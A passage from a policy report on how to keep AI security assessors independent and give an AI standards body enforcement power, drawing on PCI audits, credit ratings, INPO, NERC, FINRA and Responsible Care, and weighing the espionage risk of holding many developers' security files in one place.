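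Non-compliance was so common that this is weaker evidence for the standard than it first appears. Verizon also found that four in five companies were failing to comply, and by its 2017 report only 55.4 percent remained fully compliant a year after their first assessment, according to eWeek. If compliance made no difference and 80 percent of companies failed, there would still be an 11 percent chance that ten breached companies were all non-compliant. For a hundred breached companies the chance would be practically zero, so high failure rates alone cannot explain a long unbroken record.

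Hindsight is the bigger weakness in the reply. An investigator who knows a thief got in can check hundreds of controls until one turns out to be missing. Nobody examines companies without a breach as closely. If most companies have at least one lapse on any given day, investigators will find that almost every breached company was non-compliant, whether or not the standard protects anyone.

Even if the reply is true, it does little to defend the certificate. Either Target met the standard in September and stopped meeting it within ten weeks, or it didn't meet the standard in September and Trustwave missed it. Either way, people who relied on the certificate in November were wrong to think Target met the standard. A yearly certificate could go out of date just as fast for an AI developer that changes its systems every week.

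These cases do not prove that client payment made the assessors lenient, because a government inspector might also have passed Target in September and there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. They do show that the assessed companies paid after a failure. Heartland agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*. Target had reported breach costs of $248 million by the time the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* appeared. Two banks sued Trustwave for negligence along with Target, as Digital Transactions reported, but a lawsuit in which an outsider has to prove negligence is a much less certain threat to an assessor than a routine recheck.

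The PCI Security Standards Council maintains the standard but does not penalise breached businesses itself. In *If my business was deemed compliant but my system was still breached* (2012), it refers them to the card companies for any consequences. Such penalties give merchants a reason to be secure, but they barely change the assessor's incentives.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. The Council on Foreign Relations article on AI regulation compares an industry-funded testing body to this arrangement, which damaged public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

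Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of rating agencies. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more when the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of bundled loans. The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Some people at the agency could therefore see the problem, but their view did not determine the published rating.

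In 2008, New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to take payment upfront. This makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after a bad rating, but the borrower can still take its next bond to another agency. Duflo and colleagues note that in recent American history even very concentrated markets failed to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight, although they expect an auditor with few competitors to guard its reputation more carefully.

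### A new body and a contractor compared

A new body may be no more independent than a contractor. Suppose three developers each provide a third of the new body's budget, as could happen with the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If one leaves, the body loses 33 percent of its income, whereas a contractor with 40 clients of equal size would lose 2.5 percent. The contractor would therefore risk less of its income by giving a developer a poor assessment, unless that developer also provided a third of the contractor's income.

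The table applies the four kinds of independence to four possible assessors.

| Assessor | Money | Appointment | Career | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor with 40 equal clients | Can afford to lose any one client | Weak, since the developer can hire a rival | Staff may want to work for a client | Limited by each contract |
| New body with three developers as funders | Weak, since each provides a third | Developers cannot hire a rival, but they may choose its leaders | Many staff may come from its funders | Depends on what members agree to share |
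| Institute with charitable funding | Strong towards developers | Weak, since the developer decides whether to let it in | Staff may want to work for a developer | Weak without a right of access |
| Public agency with inspection powers | Strong towards developers | Strong, since the law gives it the job | Staff may want to work for a developer | Strong within the law |

One advantage of a new body over contractors is that a developer that dislikes its report cannot hire another assessor. But funders with seats on the board can influence the body in ways that a contractor's client cannot. They may help choose its chief executive, set its budget and decide what it examines. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, this does not guarantee independence, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest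 and a board's priorities can drift.

The article proposes that no money from AI companies go into writing the rules. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and organisations with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Companies would also have to commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

This is a good way to protect the rules, but someone still has to fund the standard-setter. Money from outside the industry makes it independent of developers, but it still depends on its funders. A government can cut a grant after an election, and a foundation can lose interest.

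### Helping to write a standard and selling services under it

A firm that helps write a standard can profit from its contents. The firm might favour a test it already sells, or wording so complicated that developers need its advice. It might also weaken a requirement that its clients find expensive. A rule about who pays the assessor would not address this conflict, because the firm may have no financial tie to a particular developer's audit.

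Dan Lahav, for example, is chief executive of the testing firm Irregular and co-authored the RAND report that introduced the five security levels. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on Irregular's website, says developers can use the framework to inform their security plans. RAND's call for outside testing from SL2 upwards could also bring testing firms more work.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Lahav shaped the report to suit his firm, Irregular. RAND drew on many other experts and published the report openly, so Irregular's competitors can use it too. Its benchmarks are not binding. Developers have to build many of the measures, such as isolated networks and limits on outgoing data, or buy them elsewhere, whereas Irregular is best known for testing models. Few people understand attacks on AI developers well, and RAND would have had less expertise if it had excluded everyone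 who sells related services.

The conflict would become more serious if a standard-setter made the levels compulsory, because developers would then have to buy assessments against a text that one of the sellers had helped shape. A reasonable rule would let practitioners contribute evidence and drafts but leave the final vote to people who do not sell assessments. It could also require a contributor's firm to wait a year or two before assessing anyone against a requirement that the contributor drafted. In a field this small, however, the wait might exclude the only firm able to perform a new test.

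Assessors also have an interest in the rules for their own work. In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Common terms could help independence, because a developer cannot choose an assessor with weaker publication rights if all assessors insist on the same ones. But assessors should not be the only people who decide how much access and payment they need.

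### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of assessor away from the developer. An agency or standard-setter could keep a list of accredited firms, remove those with conflicts and draw one at random. Suppose the list has eight firms, and five have recently advised the developer or a competitor. Drawing from the remaining three still prevents the developer from choosing a lenient assessor, but whoever runs the draw may soon have to assign the same firm again. The accord includes none of these steps, since each company hires its own external auditor.

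Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, large business customers and an industry-wide levy as alternatives to payment by the developer, but do not recommend one because there is so little evidence. They see insurers as promising because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But an insurer that covers only the developer's own losses has no reason to pay for an audit that reflects the harm to everyone else.

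Rechecks may be the hardest remedy to keep in place. Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by outside experts in 2012, but needed court approval and introduced the changes only in 2015. By 2019 it had random assignment and fixed fees but still no on-site rechecks, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that supported the experiment. Officials gave no reason, but the brief suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Two other Indian states considered the reforms and did not adopt them.

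India's central government has since required registered environmental auditors to be assigned at random nationwide, as Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could still damage the auditors' credibility.

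Rotating assessors does not remove their incentive to please clients. Gujarat's old system barred a firm from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still invented readings because the next client also wanted a good report. Disclosing financial ties helps readers judge a report but leaves the ties in place. Cooling-off periods address career incentives directly by temporarily barring staff from moving between assessors and developers. But they also shrink an already small pool of qualified people, and some experts may refuse to become assessors if it means giving up other jobs later.

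A developer that wants a credible audit can give its assessor some independence without waiting for a new body. It can sign a contract for several years, pay each year's fee in advance, give up the right to cancel because of a finding, and let the assessor publish a summary that the developer can edit only to remove secrets. It can also let a second firm, which it does not choose, recheck a fifth of the work. Near the end of the contract, the assessor will start to think about renewal, so someone other than the developer should choose its successor.

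## Where the power to enforce comes from

An honest audit report changes little if nobody acts on it. In Gujarat, better audits cut pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of penalties from the regulator. A standard-setter for AI security would also need a way to make breaking a rule worse for a developer than following it. It could draw on six sources of power.

| Source of power | Why a developer submits | Worst sanction |
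|---|---|---|
| Contract | It signed in return for something it wants | Damages, or the end of the contract |
| Membership | It wants a vote, shared information or the badge | Expulsion |
| Insurance | Its customers or lenders expect it to have cover | Loss of cover |
| Purchasing rules | It wants to sell to a buyer that demands compliance | Loss of that buyer |
| Publicity | It wants customers, staff and officials to trust it | A published finding that it failed |
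| Statute | The law leaves it no choice | Fines, or an order to stop work |

Under most of these, the developer can walk away. Suppose that following a rule costs *C*, that the chance of being caught breaking it is *p*, that the rule book sets a fine of *F*, and that taking part is worth *M* to the developer. A developer that would rather leave than pay more than *M* complies for financial reasons only if

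*C* < *p* × min(*F*, *M*)

If a security measure costs a developer $500 million and its membership is worth *M* = $50 million, a $1 billion fine deters it no more than a $50 million fine, because it can leave instead of paying. The card companies' contractual fines have some force because a shop that cannot take cards loses much of its trade, so *M* is large. A statute can raise *M* to the value of doing business in the country.

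### Nuclear operators and their institute

US nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* describes plans for INPO to set industry-wide benchmarks, evaluate plants independently, exchange operating experience and coordinate help in emergencies.

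INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants and spends roughly two weeks watching operators work, interviewing them and comparing what it finds with written criteria. These reviews were detailed from the start. In a records list from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2020), the federal agency that licenses reactors, the marked-up criteria of 1982 run to 103 pages and early reports on individual plants to about 40 or 50.

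INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5 and gives the result to the company's management but not to the public. *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994), a study of how nuclear safety changed after Three Mile Island, describes how these private ratings came to put pressure on executives. The chief executives meet every year and learn how their plants compare. An executive with a poor rating has to face colleagues who believe that an accident at his plant could close theirs.

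Insurance adds financial pressure. The operators' mutual insurer has made INPO membership a condition of cover and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. An anonymous contributor to a forum for nuclear plant workers (2012) listed lower insurance rates and less attention from regulators among the rewards of a good rating. The post is weak evidence about premiums, but it suggests that people inside the plants knew and cared about the ratings.

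INPO is backed by the NRC, which can shut a reactor down. In Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO worked only after the NRC had used that power. INPO had pressed the plant's owner for years to improve its management, with little success. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing report, and the company's leadership soon changed.

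INPO would do badly on the tests of independence used for assessors, because the industry funds it and utility executives make up its board. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the nuclear industry, but it only gives INPO advice. The NRC also lacks access to some of INPO's information. In a reply to a records request, the NRC (2019) said that its agreement with INPO gave it no access to the operating experience reports that plants exchange through INPO's network. GAO (1991), the audit office of Congress, reviewed the NRC's relationship with INPO at the request of two members of Congress, who thought that INPO's evaluations could supplement the NRC's own work if the agency used them properly.

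US reactors have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the early 1980s, and INPO's supporters cite this as proof that it works. But the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and operators earn more when a reactor keeps running, so it is impossible to tell from the trend alone how much INPO contributed.

### The electric grid

For decades the North American Electric Reliability Council wrote voluntary rules for power companies. On 14 August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people. A joint US and Canadian task force found that companies had broken several of the council's rules, but the council had no power to penalise them.

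Congress responded by making reliability rules compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The council became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises. Industry experts draft each rule, including those on cybersecurity, and power companies and other interested groups vote on it. FERC then approves the rule or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a subject but cannot write the rule itself.

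Regional organisations audit the companies on NERC's behalf. When an auditor finds a breach, the regional organisation or NERC can propose a penalty. The maximum is now about $1.5 million per violation per day. NERC files the penalty with FERC, which has at least 30 days to decide whether to review it before it takes effect. In January 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty against one company for 127 violations of the security rules. It withheld the company's name because attackers could have used it.

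A power company that dislikes a rule cannot opt out, because the law covers every significant owner and operator of the high-voltage grid. In the inequality, *M* is the value of the whole business. The industry still has a large say in the wording of the rules, and its voting can be slow. FERC approved one major revision of the security rules in November 2013, but it did not take effect until July 2016.

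### Stockbrokers

FINRA's power also comes from compulsory membership. Federal law requires brokers and dealers to join a national securities association, in practice FINRA, which can discipline them for breaking its rules or federal securities law (U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, *Memorandum and Order*, 2026).

FINRA has to bring specific charges, let the member defend itself and keep a record. A panel of three hears the case. The member can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court of appeals. The SEC can confirm, change or cancel a penalty. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and because membership is compulsory, an expelled firm has to leave the brokerage business.

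Most AI proposals that cite FINRA as their model leave this feature out. In the podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, makes the usual case for copying FINRA. She argues that industry can act faster than a government body, while government oversight keeps it from acting alone. But writing rules quickly does not make enforcement quick. In the North Carolina case, FINRA charged the broker Frank Black in September 2015, fined him and his firm, and barred him from the industry for life. He appealed in May 2019 to the SEC, which took more than four and a half years to decide and then set aside the lifetime bar.

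### A programme without sanctions

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much less power to enforce it. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes for its members. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. In its first years, nobody outside the companies certified that they followed the codes, and the programme had no penalties for companies that did not.

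*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested two predictions about the programme. Supporters expected members to improve as good practice became normal among their peers, while critics expected some members to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The study compared the pollution of members and non-members over several years. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the sample covered 1,500 chemical companies and that the study adjusted for plant size and products.

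Members reduced their pollution, but significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even a powerful self-regulatory body's influence, and that self-regulation "is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

Companies chose whether to join the association, so members may have differed from other firms in ways that the adjustments missed, such as having more plants that were harder to clean up. The study is therefore better evidence that the codes failed to push members ahead than that joining made a company worse. It also concerns routine pollution, which companies have to report to the government. If members could fall behind on something that outsiders could measure, they should be able to fall behind even more easily on a secret security system.

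Lenox's later paper explains why such programmes attract weak members. A company with poor practices gains the most from a shared badge (adverse selection). Once it joins, it can relax its standards because the other members protect its reputation (moral hazard). Companies that stay out still benefit when the industry's image improves (free riding). An AI developer could do any of these. For example, it could join a security consortium to reassure customers, postpone the expensive controls, and count on nobody finding out.

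In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that more successful programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, check compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for making new rules. He also says his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. If he is right, publicity had some effect after all, but it came from two outside researchers using data that the government had forced companies to disclose.

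### What is different about AI developers

INPO began with dozens of member companies, most of which sold electricity in separate territories. One utility gained little from another's troubles and could send an engineer to help. The leading AI developers, by contrast, are few and compete for the same customers and researchers. If one admits to a break-in, its rivals can use that to win customers, and a developer that votes to punish a rival may only want to weaken it.

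US AI developers also have no licence that the government could revoke. A reactor operator needs a licence from the NRC, and a broker has to register with the SEC, but a developer needs no general permission to train a model. The government has other ways to apply pressure, such as the export-control order it used against Anthropic in June 2026. In the podcast, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, says that many in the industry regard the government's nominally voluntary model evaluations as mandatory. He adds that these evaluations cover only the risk of someone using a model for cyberattacks.

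Informal pressure of this kind could support a private standard, much as the NRC supports INPO. But the NRC follows published rules when it closes a reactor. If a developer cannot tell which security failures would lead the government to intervene, the threat gives it little reason to fix any particular one. A new administration may also drop the threat.

The industry has had no accident like Three Mile Island either. The closest event in 2026 was the faulty test set-up at Irregular, and the four developers affected disclosed their cases one by one. A theft of model weights might do even less to unite the industry. The thief has good reason to keep quiet, the damage may appear months later in an attack on somebody else, and customers might conclude that one company was careless, not that every company was at risk.

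Jennifer Nash, who has studied such codes, argues that trade associations have regulated their own members only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The public may already see AI this way, which could explain why three rivals are discussing a standards authority. But public distrust can lead companies to form a consortium without giving it the power to enforce its standards. Responsible Care began this way and had no sanctions.

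A serious accident might create the missing pressure, but it might also destroy whatever the industry had built. Nguyen warns that if a new body neglects national security, the first national security crisis will end it, however independent it is. If developers wait for such an accident before giving a body real powers, the government may design the replacement in a hurry.

### Expelling one of three founders

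SAFA, the planned standards authority, is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set it up, and an assessor discovers that one of them lets a single employee, acting alone, copy its model weights. Suppose also that the company refuses to change its system.

The other two could vote to expel it. SAFA would then lose that founder's funding and all incident reports from one of the most important targets in the industry. The expelled founder would keep its models, its customers and its unsafe system. It could say that two competitors had used a technical rule against it, and some customers would believe it. Each remaining founder would also know that it could be expelled next, which gives it a reason to prefer a mild response. So even if the charter allows expulsion, it might never happen.

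A charter could improve on this with smaller penalties that do not drive the member out. An independent panel with no founders on it could suspend a member's vote, publish the finding once the weakness is fixed, or require a second assessor at the member's expense. Each founder could also deposit money with an outside trustee when it joins, and lose the deposit if it leaves before carrying out the panel's decisions. A $300 million deposit would raise the cost of leaving in the earlier example from $50 million to $350 million, which is enough to enforce many security measures, though not one that costs $500 million. Lawyers would have to draft the deposit terms carefully, because American courts can refuse to enforce a contractual payment that is a punishment rather than a reasonable estimate of loss.

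Large customers could add to *M*. If banks and federal agencies bought only from developers in good standing, expulsion would cost a founder revenue. But this works only if customers keep to the rule when the developer of a popular model loses its standing. A bank that has built its software on that model may prefer to make an exception.

### How far the law lets a private body punish

A body with FINRA's powers would face a constitutional objection that has already reached several courts. The US Constitution limits how far Congress can give government power to private organisations. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can help to regulate only if a government agency supervises it and has the final say.

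Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City, used this argument against FINRA. According to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA filed a complaint in 2019 accusing Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022 a hearing panel ordered the firm to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and to stop the violations. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had broken that order more than 35,000 times, and in April 2023 it began a fast-track procedure to expel the firm.

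In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not complete its fast-track expulsion of Alpine until the SEC had reviewed it or the time for seeking review had passed. The court was ruling on a preliminary injunction, so it found only that Alpine would probably win on this point. It was concerned that an expelled firm could go out of business before any government official had looked at the case. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025.

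FINRA changed its rules the same day. According to an SEC notice (2025), an expulsion now takes effect only after the SEC has finished its review, or after the firm's 30 days to request one have passed without a request. The change applies to ordinary and fast-track disciplinary cases, and to decisions that cancel a firm's membership or refuse to let a disqualified firm stay. FINRA did not change its other sanctions.

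Alpine's broader challenge failed on 23 April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts. She held that FINRA is a private body and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) explains that the eighth claim, that firms facing penalties have a right to a jury, must go directly to an appeals court. One of Alpine's lawyers told Financial Planning that the firm would appeal (*Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

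Other challenges to FINRA continue. The North Carolina court dismissed Frank Black's suit in March 2026 because the case belonged in the appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, where his petitions were pending. In *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a campaigning law group, argues that the SEC hardly supervises FINRA during investigations. The group wants courts to treat FINRA either as part of the government, with all the constitutional limits that apply, or as a private body that needs much closer supervision. In July, a Sixth Circuit panel declined to rehear a similar case (Bantz, 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*). By 19 October, a broker had asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its in-house procedure (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged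 To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

FINRA's model has therefore survived so far, on the condition that a government agency can review the harshest penalty before it takes effect. NERC's arrangement already works similarly for fines. Congress could give a private AI body comparable powers, but the Supreme Court could take up one of these cases and change the conditions after the body had started work.

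Review takes time, and the two brokers' cases show the drawbacks of enforcing a penalty during review and of delaying it. Black stayed barred while he waited for the SEC, which then cancelled the bar. Alpine stayed in business while it contested its expulsion. FINRA's appeal council upheld that expulsion in March 2025, subject to review, as InvestmentNews reported in *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025). Four months later, Alpine was still disputing the findings in a brief it filed with the SEC (Alpine Securities, 2025).

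If an AI developer's weights are poorly protected, a year's delay could make the penalty pointless, because someone could steal the weights in the meantime. A law creating a FINRA for AI could address this by giving the supervising agency emergency power to order an immediate repair or stop work on a model for a few weeks. The private body would recommend the order and a government official would issue it. The slower argument about fines or expulsion could follow.

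### When rivals set standards together

SAFA would have no government power, so the nondelegation doctrine would not apply to it. Its legal risk comes from antitrust law, which limits agreements among competitors. The leading case on standards is the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.*

The National Fire Protection Association, a private group, publishes a model electrical code that many states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members considered a proposal to allow plastic as an alternative to steel for conduit, the tubing that protects electric wires. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at the annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

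Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued. A jury found that the steel companies had broken none of the association's rules but had subverted its process, and it awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. The steel companies claimed the immunity that protects people who lobby the government, because governments would adopt the code. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that companies that help set a private standard and have an economic interest in it have no such immunity for the standard's own effect on the market. The Court also said that private standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgment and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing the result.

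The decision remains the governing precedent, and an AI security standard could easily raise the issue. Suppose the three SAFA founders had access to the higher-grade encryption devices reserved for the government and its contractors, voted to require them, and persuaded large customers to buy only from certified developers. A smaller developer that could not get the devices would lose sales because of a rule its competitors wrote. The founders would need evidence that the required devices stopped attacks that cheaper ones did not.

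Antitrust law also limits a consortium's power to expel members. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that firms needed to compete. A consortium can therefore expel a member with little legal risk if nobody asks for its certificate, because the expulsion does little harm. The risk grows as the certificate becomes more valuable.

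Congress has reduced the legal risk for some standards bodies. Under a 2004 law, a body that notifies the government of its activities and follows open, balanced procedures pays only actual damages instead of triple, and courts must weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it, so SAFA's founders could still face lawsuits like those already filed over an alleged slowdown pact.

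Giving the final vote to people without a stake in any developer would help make the standard fairer and easier to defend, as would government supervision. When the SEC approves FINRA's rules and FERC approves NERC's, courts are much less likely to treat the rules as a private deal between competitors. A consortium with no official oversight avoids the constitutional question but has to face antitrust challenges without that protection.

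### What a contractor can do about a breach

A contractor has no members to expel. If it finds copies of the weights with only one approval each, it can report this to the developer's board and can issue a qualified opinion, which says the developer met the criteria except in a stated respect. If the developer conceals the problem or limits the contractor's access, the contractor can refuse to give an opinion or resign. Whether it can tell anyone outside the company depends on the contract and the law.

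These steps are enough when someone else has made the opinion valuable. Company auditors in the United States cannot fine a client either, but the law makes their resignation a severe threat. A publicly traded company must file audited accounts, and it must tell investors within four business days if its auditor resigns. An auditor that finds a serious illegal act, and sees the company's leaders fail to deal with it, must also follow a legal procedure that ends with a report to the SEC.

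Little of this exists for AI security, although Illinois requires safety audits. The accord sets no penalties. A developer could receive a qualified audit opinion on its protection against theft and do nothing about it, unless the law or a contract with a customer required it to act.

The contractor's tools may still be enough for the lower security levels. A developer that wants to fix its problems needs only an accurate list of them, and most measures up to SL2 or SL3 are worth their cost to the developer anyway. A bank that buys AI services can write into its contract that the developer must pass on any qualified opinion within ten days, and that the bank may leave without penalty if the developer has not fixed the problem within ninety days. If several customers had such terms, a qualified opinion from the contractor would cost the developer money even without a new institution.

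Customers have less reason to insist on SL4 and SL5, where the measures cost far more and most of the benefit goes to other people. A bank cares whether its own data leaks and whether the service keeps running, and a foreign intelligence agency may be able to copy the weights without affecting either. Only a government, or a body it backs, has both the reason to demand protection at those levels and the power to stop a developer that refuses.

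## Access to secrets and the risk of gathering them in one place

To judge a developer's security, an assessor needs to see the information most useful to a thief, including network plans, unrepaired weaknesses and records of past break-ins. If the developer withholds this material, the assessor has to take its word that its systems are secure. But spies can steal any copies the assessor keeps, and the danger grows when one organisation holds such files on every developer. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every developer's models would become "one of the world's highest-value espionage targets".

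Stolen files would show a thief where to start, but the thief would still have to break into the developer to get the weights. Some of the information would soon be out of date, because a developer can repair a software flaw in days, but a plan of a data centre's walls and cables could stay useful for as long as the building stands.

### One store or six

Suppose six developers have their security assessed every year, and anyone who stores the resulting files has a 4 percent chance of losing them to an intruder in a given year. The figure is invented. If *n* contractors each hold one developer's file, each has a chance *p* of a breach, and the breaches are independent, then the chance of any breach and the expected number of developers exposed are

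*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* and *E* = *np*

If one organization holds every developer's files, a breach, which has probability *p*, exposes all *n* developers at once. The expected number of developers exposed, *E*, is therefore *np*, the same as with a shared testing firm.

| Who holds the files | Chance of any breach | Expected developers exposed | Chance that all six are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
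| One body, or one contractor serving all six, at 4% | 4% | 0.24 | 4% |
| Six unconnected contractors, each at 4% | 21.7% | 0.24 | 1 in 244 million |
| Six contractors, each at 4%, with a shared software flaw | 13.4% | 0.24 | 2% |
| One holder that attracts more attacks, at 10% | 10% | 0.60 | 10% |
| One holder with much better defences, at 1% | 1% | 0.06 | 1% |

Splitting the files among six contractors makes a breach more than five times as likely, but each breach exposes only one developer.

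The last two rows matter because spies choose their targets, whereas the faulty test set-up at Irregular affected several clients by accident. Spies have reason to put more effort into breaching a store with six files than a store with one. But a single holder can also spend more on defence. If six contractors would each spend $2 million a year protecting their files, one body could spend $12 million on a single isolated network.

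A single body exposes fewer developers on average only if its own risk of a breach stays below 4 percent. If its risk is between 4 and 21.7 percent, a breach is less likely than with six contractors, but more developers are exposed on average. A state that would be satisfied with any frontier model needs only one useful file, so the chance of any breach matters most when defending against it, and a single store at that level of risk does better. The number of developers exposed matters more for repairs, because after a theft from a single store all six would have to change their defences at the same time, with help from the same few experts.

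A contractor that serves all six developers may be easier to steal secrets from than a new body, because its other clients give intruders more ways in and it has no special claim to government protection. The market could also leave one contractor serving all six without anyone deciding that it should, as nearly happened with Irregular.

The 1 in 244 million figure is the least believable in the table because it assumes that a breach at one contractor doesn't make breaches at the others more likely. In practice, contractors buy the same email services and remote-access devices, and a spy who succeeds against one will try the same method on the next. The third row assumes a 2 percent chance that a flaw in shared software exposes all six contractors, and that each contractor's own weaknesses bring its total risk back to 4 percent. The chance of losing all six files is then 1 in 50, half the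 chance of losing them from a single store with the same 4 percent risk.

### When intruders reached the holders of other people's secrets

Nobody can derive the 4 percent figure from past breaches, because nobody has counted the firms that avoided a breach or never noticed one. Past breaches do show what intruders look for and what happens to clients.

The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that show a new login code every 30 seconds. By 2009, more than 25,000 organisations had about 40 million of them, according to eWeek. On 17 March 2011, RSA disclosed that intruders had taken information related to SecurID. It assured customers that the information did not enable a successful direct attack on any of them. In June, RSA admitted that someone had used the information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA offers to replace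 compromised SecureID tokens*.

Lockheed began replacing 45,000 tokens, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. A critic in the article complained that RSA had told clients too little to protect themselves. RSA offered replacements to other high-risk customers. Coviello (2011), RSA's executive chairman, told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that he knew of only one organisation attacked with the help of the stolen information, and that it had reported the attack as unsuccessful. RSA sold a product and did not assess its clients, but the theft from RSA still forced Lockheed to replace equipment that the thief had never touched.

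FireEye's work was closer to an assessor's, since clients hired it to test their defences and investigate break-ins. In late 2020 its staff followed up an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone, and found an intruder they believed was working for a foreign state. In *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, FireEye's chief executive told Congress that the intruder had stolen tools the firm used to test clients' security (Mandia, 2021). FireEye published more than 500 countermeasures, and by February 2021 it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools.

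According to FireEye's disclosure, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2020), the intruder mainly sought information about certain government customers. At the time, FireEye had seen no evidence that the intruder stole data from the main systems holding client information from its investigations and consulting. Its clients therefore seem to have escaped serious harm, but the intruder had targeted a security firm to learn about its clients, and a spy might do the same with an AI assessor.

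FireEye also had unusual resources for limiting the damage. More than 100 employees, several times the whole staff of a small assessor such as Apollo Research, worked on the investigation almost around the clock. They found malicious code hidden in updates to SolarWinds network software. According to Mandia, the code led to breaches at dozens of organisations and left thousands more vulnerable. If six assessors had all run this software, one attacker could have taken six developers' files.

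Public bodies have had similar breaches. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, receives material that can include banks' vulnerability assessments and security protocols, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Major banks restrict data sharing after OCC cyber breach*. Between May 2023 and February 2025, hackers had access to more than 100 OCC email accounts and about 150,000 emails, Banking Dive reports. JPMorgan Chase, BNY and Bank of America then limited what they sent the OCC, according to unnamed sources. Citi had not been sending classified information by email, so it did not change its practice.

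The breach therefore reduced the OCC's access to bank information, although its examiners at the banks' own offices kept the access they needed, according to an OCC spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*. A voluntary body for AI would be more vulnerable to this reaction, because developers could stop sharing altogether.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran a system even closer to a central store of security files. It held chemical plants' vulnerability assessments and security plans, including the location of their defences. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* describes how an intruder got into a remote-access device in front of the system in January 2024 and returned several times over two days. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, all of which was encrypted with keys the intruder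 could not reach. It still had to warn every participant because it could not rule out that someone had seen the files.

### Leaving the files with the developer

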